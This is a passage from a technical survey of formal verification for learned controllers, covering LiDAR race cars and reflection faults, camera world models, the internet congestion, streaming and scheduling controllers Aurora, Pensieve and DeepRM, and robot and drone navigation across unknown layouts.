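According to the table, in the runs with covered surfaces the ten verified controllers were safe 90 times out of 100 and the two unverified ones 19 times out of 20. Ivanov and colleagues conclude from these runs that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance", but the verified controllers were no safer than the unverified ones. The runs support the narrower claim that the model was fairly accurate when few rays were reflected.

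Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a controller is more sensitive to its inputs if its proof needs smaller pieces. In the unmodified hallway, controllers verified with 0.5-centimetre pieces were safe in 52 of 70 runs, compared with 12 of 30 for those that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces. But six of the seven controllers in the better group were trained with TD3, and the seventh, trained with DDPG, was safe in only two runs, so the training algorithm may explain the whole difference.

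### A correct proof about the wrong hallway

This difference between behaviour in the model and in the world is called the sim-to-real gap. The proofs held for a model in which every ray stops at the first wall and returns the distance to it. In the real hallway, shiny surfaces deflected some rays, and the sensor then reported no obstacle in that direction. A wall 0.75 metres away could read as 5 metres and so look like an opening in the network's input.

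The model was otherwise accurate. When the team parked the car at a known position, more than 90 per cent of the rays that were not reflected came within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction.

The team tested this explanation in simulation by removing five random rays near the turn. DDPG 64 × 64 number 1, which had crashed in every unmodified run, was safe in 24 per cent of simulated runs, and DDPG 128 × 128 number 2 was safe in 51 per cent. The first TD3 controller of each size, both safe in nine of ten real runs, were safe in 75 and 83 per cent of simulated runs. The weak and strong controllers therefore ranked in the same order with simulated faults as they had in the hallway.

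### Adding the reflections to the model

Modeling missing rays would not have made these controllers safe. The simulations had already produced crashes, so a sound verifier could not have proved the property. The failed proof would still have been a useful warning about DDPG 64 × 64 number 1 before it hit a wall.

A fault model must also limit how many rays can go missing at once. If all of them could, the readings would contain no information and no controller could be safe. With a limit of five of the 21 rays, there would be 27,896 possible patterns of missing rays at each decision. A verifier could cover them all together by letting each reading lie anywhere between the true distance and 5 metres, but that includes many readings that no reflection would produce, and the car might crash on some of those.

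Training a controller to cope with reflections was harder. Ivanov and colleagues varied the starting conditions and added measurement noise, which are standard ways to narrow the sim-to-real gap, but neither DDPG nor TD3 produced a robust controller. This noise prepares a network for small errors, but a reflection can change a reading by several metres. The researchers suggest trying convolutional networks, or recurrent ones, which keep a memory of earlier readings and so could recognise that a wall disappearing within a tenth of a second is a fault. However, convolutional networks are harder to verify, because existing closed-loop tools have to expand each layer into a much larger one.

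In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used the recordings from the real runs to address both problems. They trained one network to predict which rays are reflected at each position and heading, and added it to the observation model. They trained another, a denoiser, to clean up faulty scans before they reach the controller. They then proved that TD3 64 × 64 number 2, with the denoiser in front of it, takes the turn safely under the predicted reflections.

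The proof was split into 8,236 pieces that took about three hours each, or roughly 24,600 hours of computing in total. The original proof for the same controller, without reflections, took about 90 hours. The comparison is rough because the machines differed, but most of the increase comes from the number of pieces.

It is less clear how well the learned reflections match the hallway. The network used in the proof labelled every ray correctly in 87 per cent of scans, but it had been trained on those same scans. Waite and colleagues kept none for testing because they had only 115 recorded runs. In the worst case, the model's scan produced a steering command that differed by the full 30 degrees from the command for the real scan. Without the denoiser, the model predicted that DDPG 128 × 128 number 3 would be safe in 29 per cent of runs, although that controller had crashed every time. For TD3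 128 × 128 number 2, the model predicted 98 per cent. Waite and colleagues compare this with a real figure of 90 per cent, but the published table from the original study has five safe runs out of ten. Waite and colleagues did not drive the car with the denoiser installed.

An easier option is to watch for bad scans while the car is running. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* tests such monitors on the simulated car with three or five rays missing.

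### Bounding the error without a sensor model

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) verifies a similar car without modelling its LiDAR. A network and a filter use 21 rays to estimate how far the car has strayed from its ideal path, and a hand-written rule steers fully left or fully right in response. The verification requires only a bound on the estimate's error.

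Conformal prediction gives a statistical bound on this error. In the simplest version, one records the largest error in each of 1,000 runs and sorts the results. A new run is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its largest error will be no greater than the 951st smallest. Geng and colleagues improved on this by using a different bound for each part of the track, because most of the error occurs near the corner. They used these bounds to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car stays about 20 centimetres from the walls for 5 seconds.

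The calculation typically took around 200 hours. Whenever the estimate allowed either a left or a right turn, the verifier had to follow both, and the number of branches grew exponentially. Geng and colleagues kept the number to 300 by merging similar branches, which makes the reachable set larger.

This guarantee applies to a starting position chosen at random, so it is weaker than a proof that covers every starting position. It also assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, which here came from a simulator. A bound calibrated in a hallway without reflections would not have applied in the hallway where the original car crashed. Because a person wrote the steering rule, the result does not show that the method would work with a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

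Other researchers have divided the problem into parts. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) verified a simulated LiDAR car on any track made from five kinds of segment. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) similarly divides an aircraft's taxiing by lighting, analyzing 20 steps in bright light separately from 20 in the dark.

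### Learned models of what a camera would record

Geometry gives a formula for each LiDAR ray, but no comparable formula exists for a camera image of a street. Researchers therefore train a network to produce the image a camera would record in each state, and verify the controller together with this network.

Early versions used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images from the state and a few random numbers. These numbers vary the images but have no physical meaning, so the verifier has to allow for every value in a wide range. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the random numbers, so that each state produces exactly one image. The method was tested on four controllers trained by reinforcement learning, including those for a cart-pole and a braking car. The range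 of possible margins by which each property held or failed was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

Geng and colleagues also train the image network so that the controller acts on its images as it would on the originals. This helps because a small error in the pixels can still change the action. But when they gave this goal too much weight, the images got much worse even though the car's behaviour still matched. The network had learned to produce images that worked for one controller instead of images that matched the camera's, so a proof for a different controller would need a new image network.

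A real camera can record different images from the same position, for example when the light changes. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) restore this variation with inputs that represent physical quantities such as lighting. A proof then covers a stated range of conditions, including light that flickers between extremes, because the conditions can change independently at every step.

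Akinwande and colleagues studied a car that has to stop before an obstacle, with a braking controller trained by DDPG. The state consists of only two numbers, distance and speed, and they divided the possible states into 10,000 cells. In the greyscale version, an earlier method had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. They settled all of them in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Of these cells, 6,536 were safe and 3,464 contained at least one crash. In the colour version they settled more than 80 per cent in 550 hours, and nearly all of the rest were still unanalysed. They had to replace the part of the controller that estimates distance with a type of network that is easier to verify.

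The complete result uses the less realistic images. Akinwande and colleagues kept an older GAN for the greyscale version, and it scored 0.449 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match. Their own image network, used in the colour version, scored 0.823. A crash found with either network might not happen with the real camera, and a cell that passed might still be unsafe.

Engineers could read the LiDAR equations and see that they left out reflections, but nobody can read these trained image networks to find out what they omit. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their network to the camera it replaces. Comparing images can show that the network and the camera agree on the frames tested, but those frames, like the training data, may not include an unusual glare or shadow. In both studies, the "real" images used for comparison came from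 a simulator, not a physical camera.

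## Controllers for internet traffic, video streaming and job scheduling

A LiDAR scan contains about a thousand readings, and a camera image contains far more. Learned controllers for computer networks work with much less: a few averages, such as delay and packet loss, which software measures directly. This made them look like good candidates for formal verification. Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL to verify them, and tried it on three:

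- Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet.
- Pensieve chooses the picture quality for each four-second chunk of a streamed video.
- DeepRM decides which waiting job a computing cluster should start next.

The three controllers' networks have 48, 384 and 20 neurons. They can be this small because experts had already picked out useful measurements as inputs. These inputs also make requirements easier to write. For example, "no packets lost in the last ten intervals" is a condition on ten numbers, whereas a pedestrian is hard to define in terms of pixels.

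The environment is much harder to model. No known equations describe how the internet will respond to a given sending rate, as the equations of motion do for the pendulum. The emulated links used to train these controllers leave out many details of the internet, and even a policy trained on live traffic can meet new conditions when a route changes or other senders join.

### Bounded model checking

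whiRL treats each possible input to the network as a state. The user supplies three conditions: I(x) is true if x is a possible starting state, T(x, x′) is true if x′ can follow x, and B(x) is true if the agent misbehaves in x. The tool then searches for a run of k states that satisfies:

I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and (B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ))

This method is called bounded model checking. whiRL makes k copies of the network, with the exponential increase in computation described earlier, and passes the combined network to Marabou, the verifier that also checked the docking certificates. Any solution Marabou finds is a run that violates the property being checked. If there is no solution, the property is verified only for runs of up to k states, so users start with a small k and raise it as far as their computing resources allow.

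The formula above checks a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a sender eventually speeds up on an empty link. A short run can't violate a liveness property by itself, because the good event might come next. whiRL therefore looks for a loop, a run that contains no good state and ends in a state it has already visited. With G(x) true for good states, the query is:

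I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and not G(x₁) and … and not G(xₖ) and (xₖ = xᵢ for some i < k)

A system that can enter such a loop can stay in it forever. An endless run could also avoid the good states without repeating itself, and this search would not find it.

### A transition rule that fixes only what is certain

The condition T has to describe how the network responds to the agent. Nobody knows this, so Eliyahu and colleagues include in T only what must be true.

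Aurora's input covers the last ten intervals, with three numbers for each. The latency ratio is the current delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrived. The latency gradient shows how fast the delay is rising or falling. After each decision, the oldest interval drops out, the other nine move one place, and a new one is added. T requires this shift but barely constrains the new measurements. The shift also saves the verifier work, because 27 of the 30 inputs in the next state are already known.

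Like any over-approximation, the rule keeps proofs sound, because every run that could happen on the real internet satisfies it.

However, the rule also allows runs that cannot happen. For example, it allows the delay to rise by 10 milliseconds every second for ever without exceeding its minimum by more than 1 per cent. If whiRL returned such a run as a counterexample, an engineer would have to notice that it was spurious and tighten the rule.

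### Aurora's sending rate

Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora in two situations. In excellent conditions, every packet arrives, the delay is within 1 per cent of its minimum, and the latency gradient is between -0.01 and 0.01. Under heavy loss, at most half the packets arrive while the delay stays near its minimum. This happens on links with small buffers, which drop packets instead of queueing them. They allowed any state as a starting state, because a congestion controller has to work under whatever network conditions it encounters.

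| Property | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In excellent conditions, the rate does not stay the same for ever | liveness | no violation up to k = 10 |
| In excellent conditions, the rate eventually rises | liveness | violated at k = 2 |
| Under heavy loss, the rate falls at once | safety | violated at k = 1 |
| Under heavy loss, the rate eventually falls | liveness | no violation up to k = 8, timeout at k = 9 and 10 |

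In the k = 2 counterexample, Aurora keeps cutting its rate on a good link until it reaches the lowest possible rate, and then stays there. Under the formula, a loop at k = 2 is a state that leads directly back to itself, so all ten intervals must look the same. This is plausible because none of Aurora's inputs records the sending rate, and a link with spare capacity looks just as good after a cut as before it. The neural network therefore receives the same input and cuts the rate again. If each cut took off 5 per cent, the rate would halve in 14 steps.

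In the k = 1 counterexample, Aurora holds its rate steady despite high and fluctuating loss. This matters less if Aurora cuts the rate soon afterwards, and the last property in the table concerns whether it does. Queries for this property took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6 and hours up to k = 8. At k = 9 the query timed out after 24 hours.

Amir and colleagues settled this property for runs of any length with an extended tool, whiRL 2.0, and a method called k-induction. The method checks whether k consecutive states, starting anywhere, could all fail to be good, rather than looking for a loop. If they could not, no endless run can avoid the good states, because it would have to contain k states in a row that are not good.

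For heavy loss, the proof succeeded at k = 5 after about four and a half hours. So once all ten intervals show heavy loss, Aurora cannot go five steps in a row without cutting its rate. This also rules out the longer loops on which the first tool had timed out.

Amir and colleagues also report a proof, at k = 2, that Aurora's rate eventually rises in excellent conditions. This conflicts with the earlier counterexample, which consists of two consecutive states in which Aurora fails to raise its rate. The proof would rule out any such pair, so the two results cannot both be true of the same network. Amir and colleagues say they used the property as originally formulated, and they do not explain the difference. The code for both papers is public, so someone could check the counterexample by running the network on it.

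Another of their experiments shows that a good reward indicates little about such faults. They trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same reward as the original, then searched for cases in which each copy failed to cut its sending rate despite heavy packet loss. Some copies failed only if the highest sending ratio in their history was at least twice the lowest, while for others only the absolute size of the ratios mattered.

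### Pensieve and the lowest picture quality

Pensieve has 25 inputs: the quality of the last chunk, the seconds of video in the player's buffer, the speeds and download times of the last eight chunks, the sizes of the next chunk at six quality levels, and the number of chunks left. The number of chunks left falls at every step, so no state can repeat and a search for loops would find nothing. Eliyahu and colleagues instead searched for runs of a fixed length that contain no good state, and called this bounded liveness.

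whiRL first checked whether Pensieve could stream a whole short video at the lowest quality even in good conditions. For every k from 2 to 8, whiRL found a run in which Pensieve chose the lowest quality for every chunk after the first. The longest of these videos lasts 36 seconds.

The formal definition of good conditions is rather weak because it requires only that each chunk downloads in less than the four seconds it takes to play. A four-second chunk at the lowest quality, 300 kilobits per second, contains 1.2 megabits. If it takes 3.9 seconds to download, a chunk at the next quality level, 750 kilobits per second, would take almost 10 seconds, so the lowest quality would be the right choice. However, Eliyahu and colleagues report that in their counterexamples it was clear from the inputs that a higher quality was possible.

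The published transition rule for Pensieve also doesn't connect the buffer to the download times. In reality, each new chunk adds four seconds to the buffer, and playing the video drains it. A counterexample could therefore include a buffer level that would never occur at that point.

In the opposite case, with slow downloads and a nearly empty buffer, whiRL found no run of up to eight states in which Pensieve kept choosing a quality above the lowest. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect the reward explains both results, because it heavily penalizes pauses in the video and gives too little incentive to use spare capacity.

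Amir and colleagues later proved a related property for slow connections in about 20 minutes, but the proof covers fewer cases than its description suggests. Their formula sets all eight past download times to the same value, which can be any of 111 values from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. The proof therefore omits values in between, such as 4.05 seconds, and any history in which the times vary. It also shows only that Pensieve won't choose the highest quality.

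They fixed the download times because a download's speed multiplied by its duration must equal the size of the chunk, and most neural network verifiers cannot handle the product of two unknowns. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) had the same problem in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers. They ran 160 queries for each property, each with fixed download times and a narrow range of speeds. This could not have proved that there were no faults, but it was enough to find some in single decisions, including 55 cases in which Pensieve chose the lowest quality when it should have chosen the highest.

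### DeepRM and an unclear result

Eliyahu and colleagues gave DeepRM a cluster with 10 units of processing power and 10 of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs everything for 20 steps. They checked four safety properties:

1. If the cluster is half full and five small jobs are waiting, DeepRM starts one of them.
2. If the cluster is empty and one large job is waiting, DeepRM starts it.
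3. If the cluster is full and five small jobs are waiting, DeepRM waits.
4. If the cluster is full and five large jobs are waiting, DeepRM waits.

They report counterexamples to properties 2, 3 and 4 at k = 1, and a proof of property 1. But they then say the proved property is the one about an empty cluster and a single large job, which is property 2.

Related papers do not settle which property was meant. In the 2019 study by Kazak and colleagues, the property about the single large job held and the other three failed, which fits the description. But Amir and colleagues proved that when the queue is full of identical jobs, DeepRM always prefers starting the second job to waiting, however busy the cluster is. That implies property 1, which fits the number. They also restate property 1 in another way, with an empty cluster and a queue of small jobs.

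The evidence on the full cluster is much clearer. All three papers found that DeepRM may try to start a job when there is no room for it. Amir and colleagues proved that this happens every time the queue is full of identical jobs. From the first counterexamples alone, a reader might have thought the failure was rare.

### Changing the policy to suit the verifier

All of these results are about modified versions of the published systems. Aurora originally used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped activation function, which Marabou does not support. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network until it achieved rewards similar to the original's. Pensieve and DeepRM originally chose actions at random according to probabilities computed by the network. The researchers instead trained versions that always take the action with the highest score. They warn that their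 negative results are about these variants and depend on the training data and the length of training.

The retrained Aurora may well have different faults from the original, because Amir and colleagues found that even copies with the same design and reward had different faults.

Removing the randomness could matter even more. Eliyahu and colleagues mention that random choices can keep an imperfect policy from getting stuck. If the original Pensieve chose the lowest quality with probability 0.6 in each state of the 36-second counterexample, it would do so eight times in a row in less than 2 per cent of runs, whereas the variant does so every time. Still, the variant may be closer to what people would use. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) say in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that operators commonly run such agents without the randomness after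 training.

Designers can also make a policy easier to verify from the start. Kazak and colleagues recommend leaving out redundant inputs, such as Pensieve's speeds and download times. DeepRM receives its data as a kind of image, originally meant for visualization, so infinitely many inputs all mean "half full". Some of these inputs triggered bad decisions even though they described the same situation. Using a smaller network also makes verification easier. Zangooei and colleagues compared two versions of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters. Both versions earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but about 45 per cent fewer queries were left unsettled for the smaller one.

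Verification could also help developers decide when to stop training. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora after each of seven rounds of training. The properties that held at the end already held after the first round, and the others never held, so more training of the same kind would probably not have helped. But Zangooei and colleagues found that some properties of Pensieve held at one stage and failed later, so a result for an early version may not hold for the final one.

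### Wider input ranges, one decision at a time

Researchers seem to have made little progress on closed-loop proofs for learned network controllers since Amir and colleagues' paper. More recent work mostly avoids modelling the network.

Zangooei and colleagues compare two runs of the same policy on slightly different inputs. If π is the policy, x any input in a chosen range and s a small change, the property is:

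f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

Here f measures how the two actions differ, and d is the largest difference allowed. For example, if the measured download speed goes up slightly and nothing else changes, Pensieve should not drop the video quality by several levels. The researchers' tool, diffRL, puts two copies of the network side by side and runs a separate query for each forbidden pair of choices. If a drop of three or more levels counts as a violation, there are only six such pairs. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 VNN-COMP competition includes similar checks on five video-streaming networks.

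The approach found a fault in CMARS, for example, an agent that divides radio capacity between groups of mobile users. CMARS gave one group 3 of 30 units, then gave it 29 after a change of at most 0.001 in inputs that run from 0 to 1.

For a version of Aurora with nine inputs, diffRL checked whether small changes in those inputs could turn a clear increase in the sending rate into a clear decrease. All three properties held when each input was limited to the middle 70 per cent of its range, and all three failed on the full range. Limiting all nine inputs in this way leaves only about 4 per cent of the possible combinations and excludes the extremes, where a controller is most likely to go wrong.

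These proofs assume nothing about how the network responds, so they hold for every sequence of events that keeps the inputs within the chosen range. But they don't show that a controller does its job. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a constant output would pass. The method also cannot express requirements that span several steps, such as "the rate eventually rises".

Zangooei and colleagues criticize whiRL for checking only narrow properties around fixed inputs. The criticism is fair for Pensieve but less so for Aurora, where the heavy-loss property covers every sending ratio of 2 or more. whiRL checks a few situations over several steps, while diffRL checks many situations for one step.

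### Certificates during training

Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, bring the verifier into training, much as Wendl and colleagues did for the pendulum. They start from Orca, a congestion controller that adjusts the decisions of TCP Cubic, a standard hand-written one. Cubic proposes a congestion window, which limits how much data can be in transit at once. Orca's network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and the final window is:

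window = 2²ᵃ × Cubic's window

The network can therefore shrink Cubic's window to as little as a quarter of its size or enlarge it up to fourfold. One desirable property is that the window should not grow when packets have been queueing for a long time. The verifier checks this by passing a whole range of delays through the network using range arithmetic. Suppose the current window is 100 packets, Cubic proposes 100 again, and the computed range for the network's output a is −0.5 to 0.1. The new window then lies between 50 and about 115 packets, which exceeds the limit of 100 by up to about 15. Training penalizes the size of this excess because a new policy fails almost every check, so a pass-or-fail result would give the training algorithm very little information.

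The resulting controller cut the 95th-percentile queueing delay by up to 78 per cent compared with Orca, while using a similar share of the available bandwidth. Its certificates cover large parts of the input space, but not all of it. The verifier uses ranges only for the inputs that a property mentions and fixes the others at particular values. A certificate may therefore cover every delay in a range, but only for one loss rate. As with diffRL, each certificate concerns a single decision, and the verification uses no model of the internet. The researchers later renamed the system *Canopy*.

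### Searching for the worst case instead

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, consider a closed-loop proof intractable for Sage, a more realistic learned congestion controller with 69 inputs. Proving how much data Sage delivers would require modelling its neural network, the way Linux spaces out packets, the timing of acknowledgements, the queues along the route and the changing capacity of the link, all over hundreds of round trips.

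Their tool, REGUARD, searches for bad scenarios by running the controller in its training environment. It does not simply look for poor performance, because every controller does badly when the link is down. For a sequence of network conditions e, it tries to maximize the regret:

R(e) = (reward of the best alternative in e) − (reward of the learned controller in e)

On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage slowed down so much that it delivered 94 per cent less data than BBR, one of the established hand-written alternatives. In their worst scenarios, Sage, Pensieve and a system that distributes jobs between servers performed 43 to 64 per cent below the achievable level.

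Each scenario proves that the worst case is at least as bad as that scenario, but it doesn't rule out a worse one. Hè and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the true worst case could be, but that limit depends on how close the search came to the best possible result, which is hard to know.

The search also found that Pensieve tends to choose a video quality it cannot sustain when the connection suddenly slows down. The earlier proofs could not have revealed this fault, because whiRL had checked connections that were slow from the start, and Amir and colleagues had assumed constant download times.

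REGUARD then turns its findings into simple rules that correct the controller in risky states, much like a runtime filter. These rules closed 79 to 85 per cent of the gap in the first round, while performance on ordinary traffic stayed the same or improved slightly. Retraining Sage on the difficult scenarios worked less well, because it recovered only part of the lost performance and made the controller worse in normal conditions.

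Unlike the filter for the docking spacecraft, these rules come with no proof that they prevent failure. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) also offers no such proof for the safety rule it adds to video-streaming controllers on Starlink's satellite links. On difficult connections, a version that adapts to the state of the link reduced the share of severely disrupted sessions to between 8 and 11 per cent. The paper describes the rule as "verified", meaning that it performed acceptably when the system replayed network traces.

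## Robots and drones in layouts not known in advance

Nobody can describe the internet controllers' environment with equations. A robot crossing a room has simpler physics, but its developers don't know where the furniture will be. The racing car's proofs covered one square of hallways with fixed dimensions, and they would not have applied if there had been a box on the floor. A proof that carries over to new places must cover a family of layouts and show that the robot never hits anything in any of them, from any allowed starting position.

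The number of possible layouts grows quickly with the size of the grid and the number of obstacles. There are 2,300 ways to place three obstacles on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, about 75 million ways to place five on a 10 by 10 grid, and about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to place ten on a 20 by 20 grid. A program that checked a thousand layouts per second would need about two seconds for the smallest grid, 21 hours for the next and 800 million years for the largest. If obstacles can stand anywhere, not just in grid cells, the number of layouts is infinite.

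A policy that is ideal for one layout may be a bad choice for another. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, describe an agent that must reach an exit without hitting an obstacle, which may be in any of three places. The agent cannot see its own position, only whether the obstacle is in its row, and wind sometimes blows it off course. The researchers computed a policy for each of the three layouts. Each policy did well in its own layout, but in at least one of the others it hit the obstacle at least once per run on average.

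Galesloot and colleagues then repeatedly improved a single policy on whichever layout it currently handled worst. The final policy had at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting the obstacle in any of the three layouts. Their verifier uses what the layouts have in common to find the worst one without checking each separately. It can handle families of more than 100,000 layouts. However, the family must be finite, and the policies are small tables with a few memory states, not neural networks.

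### A robot without a map

One way to verify a neural policy for every layout is to leave the layout out of the proof. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) does this for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that navigates without a map. The policy's only inputs are nine numbers: seven laser distances, 30 degrees apart, and the angle and distance to the target. It can move the robot forward 5 centimetres or turn it 30 degrees left or right. Since the policy has no other information about the room, a check on all readings in a range covers every room that could produce them.

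The team trained 780 policies, 260 with each of the algorithms PPO, Reinforce and double deep Q-network (DDQN). All reached their targets in at least 96 per cent of attempts during training, so there was no obvious reason to prefer one policy over another. The team then used the verifier Marabou to check each policy for three kinds of collision and three kinds of endless loop.

In the query for a head-on collision, the front sensor reads between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres, and the other six read at least 20, which leaves the robot room to turn. The policy fails if "forward" can get the top score, because the robot would then hit the obstacle within two steps. The other two collision queries put the obstacle 30 degrees to the left or right.

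Each loop involves more than one decision. In an alternating loop, the robot turns right, then left, and is back where it started. Since the policy always makes the same decision in the same state, the robot will repeat these two turns forever. In the other two loops, the robot turns 12 times in the same direction, completing a full circle.

To check these loops without a map, Amir and colleagues set the angle between neighbouring sensors equal to the angle of a turn. After a right turn, each sensor points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before, so six of the seven readings shift by one position. Twelve decisions involve 108 inputs, but only 14 can vary freely: 12 distances around the robot, and the angle and distance to the target.

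This works only while the robot turns on the spot. A step forward changes all seven readings by amounts that depend on the shapes of the obstacles. Without a map, it is hard to write a rule that stops an obstacle from vanishing between steps. The study therefore leaves out longer routes, including loops in which the robot keeps circling the same table.

### Almost every policy failed

| Training algorithm | Policies | Failed a collision check | Could enter an alternating loop |
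|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Reinforce | 260 | 256 | 145 |
| PPO | 260 | 236 | 214 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 failed at least one collision check, and 778 failed at least one of the six checks. The two that failed none were trained with PPO. Collision queries usually took seconds and alternating-loop queries took minutes, but about 29 per cent of the 12-step queries hit the 12-hour time limit.

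When the team ran flawed policies on a physical Turtlebot, the robot collided or got stuck, as the team had predicted from the counterexamples. Two of the training algorithms normally produce policies that choose actions at random, but the team had made these policies always take the top-scoring action. As with Pensieve, the random versions might have escaped some of the loops.

A policy can succeed in 96 per cent of attempts and still fail these checks because unsafe inputs may be rare. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of agents on a similar navigation task and a grid game. They found that unsafe inputs can cluster in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to reach, and these regions move unpredictably as training continues. Searching deliberately for failures helps but still misses some. In the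 Turtlebot study, a standard attack that adjusts the inputs step by step towards a failure found 1,421 violations of the collision properties, while Marabou found 2,126.

The two policies that passed are not proved safe, because Marabou counted a violation only if the policy preferred the bad action by a clear margin. For the collision checks, Amir and colleagues set this margin higher than the winning margin in 75 per cent of the policy's ordinary decisions. They wanted to compare the training algorithms fairly, and the algorithms produce policies that score actions on different scales. The high margin makes the 752 failures more convincing, but a policy that passed might still prefer "forward" by a small margin with an obstacle straight ahead, and the robot would hit it.

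Passing the collision checks is also little evidence that a robot is useful, since one that never moved forward would pass them all. The team therefore measured how far away an obstacle had to be before each policy would approach it. One of the two policies that passed would move forward with an obstacle about 42 centimetres ahead, while the other needed 88. A robot using the more cautious policy could fail to reach a target close to a wall.

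Later work on navigation without a map has used similar properties. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that absolute safety cannot be guaranteed for such a robot because the problem is complex and the robot can move so freely. It instead uses a list of rules about single steps, such as not driving into an obstacle in front.

### One query for every layout within bounds

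A verifier can also include the layout in the proof without fixing its details. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) does this for drone missions with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical and arithmetical conditions true, or shows that there are none. The query treats the positions of obstacles, the no-fly zones and the altitude limits as unknowns, each with stated bounds. The solver searches for a layout and a flight that together break the mission's requirements. If it finds such a pair, the engineer gets it as a counterexample. If no such pair exists, the mission is safe in every layout within the bounds, for flights up to the number of steps checked.

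A made-up example shows how one query can cover infinitely many layouts. Suppose a drone crosses each building 1 metre above the roof. Buildings may be anything from 0 to 30 metres high, and the local altitude limit may be anything from 40 to 120 metres. With h for the height and L for the limit, the solver looks for values that satisfy:

0 ≤ h ≤ 30, 40 ≤ L ≤ 120 and h + 1 > L

No combination of building height h and limit L produces a violation, because h + 1 is at most 31 and L is at least 40. The solver therefore doesn't have to check each combination separately. If buildings could be up to 45 metres high, it would find a violation, such as a 42-metre building under a 40-metre limit.

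The drone in Ain and colleagues' model moves through three-dimensional space in steps, uses up its battery, and is always in one of a few mission states, such as navigating or landing. An emergency state represents the point at which it can no longer recover safely. The model is an abstract description of a mission and contains no neural network, so a proof about it could show that the mission plan is sound, but not that a trained policy would carry it out.

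Adding a neural policy would make the query much harder. The solver would need a copy of the network for every step, as in whiRL, and a sensor model to compute the policy's inputs from obstacles whose positions are unknown. The drone study could keep the map because it left out the neural policy, whereas the Turtlebot study handled a real neural policy without modeling the map.

### Building a proof room by room

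Many layouts consist of the same few parts in different arrangements. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) divides a labyrinth into rooms and trains a separate sub-policy for each. Every sub-policy has an entry condition, an exit condition and a time limit. The exit condition of one must lie within the entry condition of the next, so that the robot leaves each room in a state the next sub-policy can handle. A planner then chooses which rooms to go through.

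Suppose a robot has to cross three rooms, and its sub-policies succeed with probabilities of at least 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99 from every state that meets their entry conditions. Out of 1,000 runs, on average at least 990 get through the first room, 970 through the second and 960 through the third. The chance of crossing all three is therefore at least:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96

This holds even if the rooms affect one another, because the figure of 0.98 applies to every entry state of the second room, however the robot left the first. Neary and colleagues prove the general version, in which the planner can also choose between routes.

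The more sub-policies a task chains together, the more reliable each one must be. For the whole task to succeed with probability 0.95, each of three equally reliable sub-policies must succeed with probability about 0.983, and each of ten with probability about 0.995.

In the main experiment, the robot had to reach its goal with probability 0.95, and the shortest route led through rooms containing lava. The planner required the sub-policy for one of these rooms to succeed with probability 0.97. The robot's moves sometimes went wrong at random, and the sub-policy had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out. The planner switched to a longer route without lava, trained the sub-policies for it, and met the 0.95 target.

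Neary and colleagues showed the benefit for unknown layouts by building four labyrinths from the same six rooms. By the fourth, they had already trained every sub-policy they needed. Before the robot had moved in that labyrinth, the method predicted that it would meet the 0.95 target there. If any of the six rooms could follow any other, six sub-policies would be enough for about 60 million different chains of ten rooms. But if the success rate were 0.99 per room, the guarantee for ten rooms would be only about 0.90.

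### Estimated and proved probabilities

The multiplication rule is a theorem, but Neary and colleagues estimated the probabilities they put into it. In the grid labyrinth, they ran each sub-policy 300 times from random entry states and used the share of successes. Suppose the three sub-policies in the example failed 3, 6 and 3 times in 300 runs. The estimates would be 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, as before. But at 95 per cent confidence for each sub-policy, the true probabilities could be as low as about 0.974, 0.961 and 0.974, and their product is 0.91, below the target. Even if a sub-policy never failed in 300 runs, the same confidence level would only show that its probability of success is at least 0.99.

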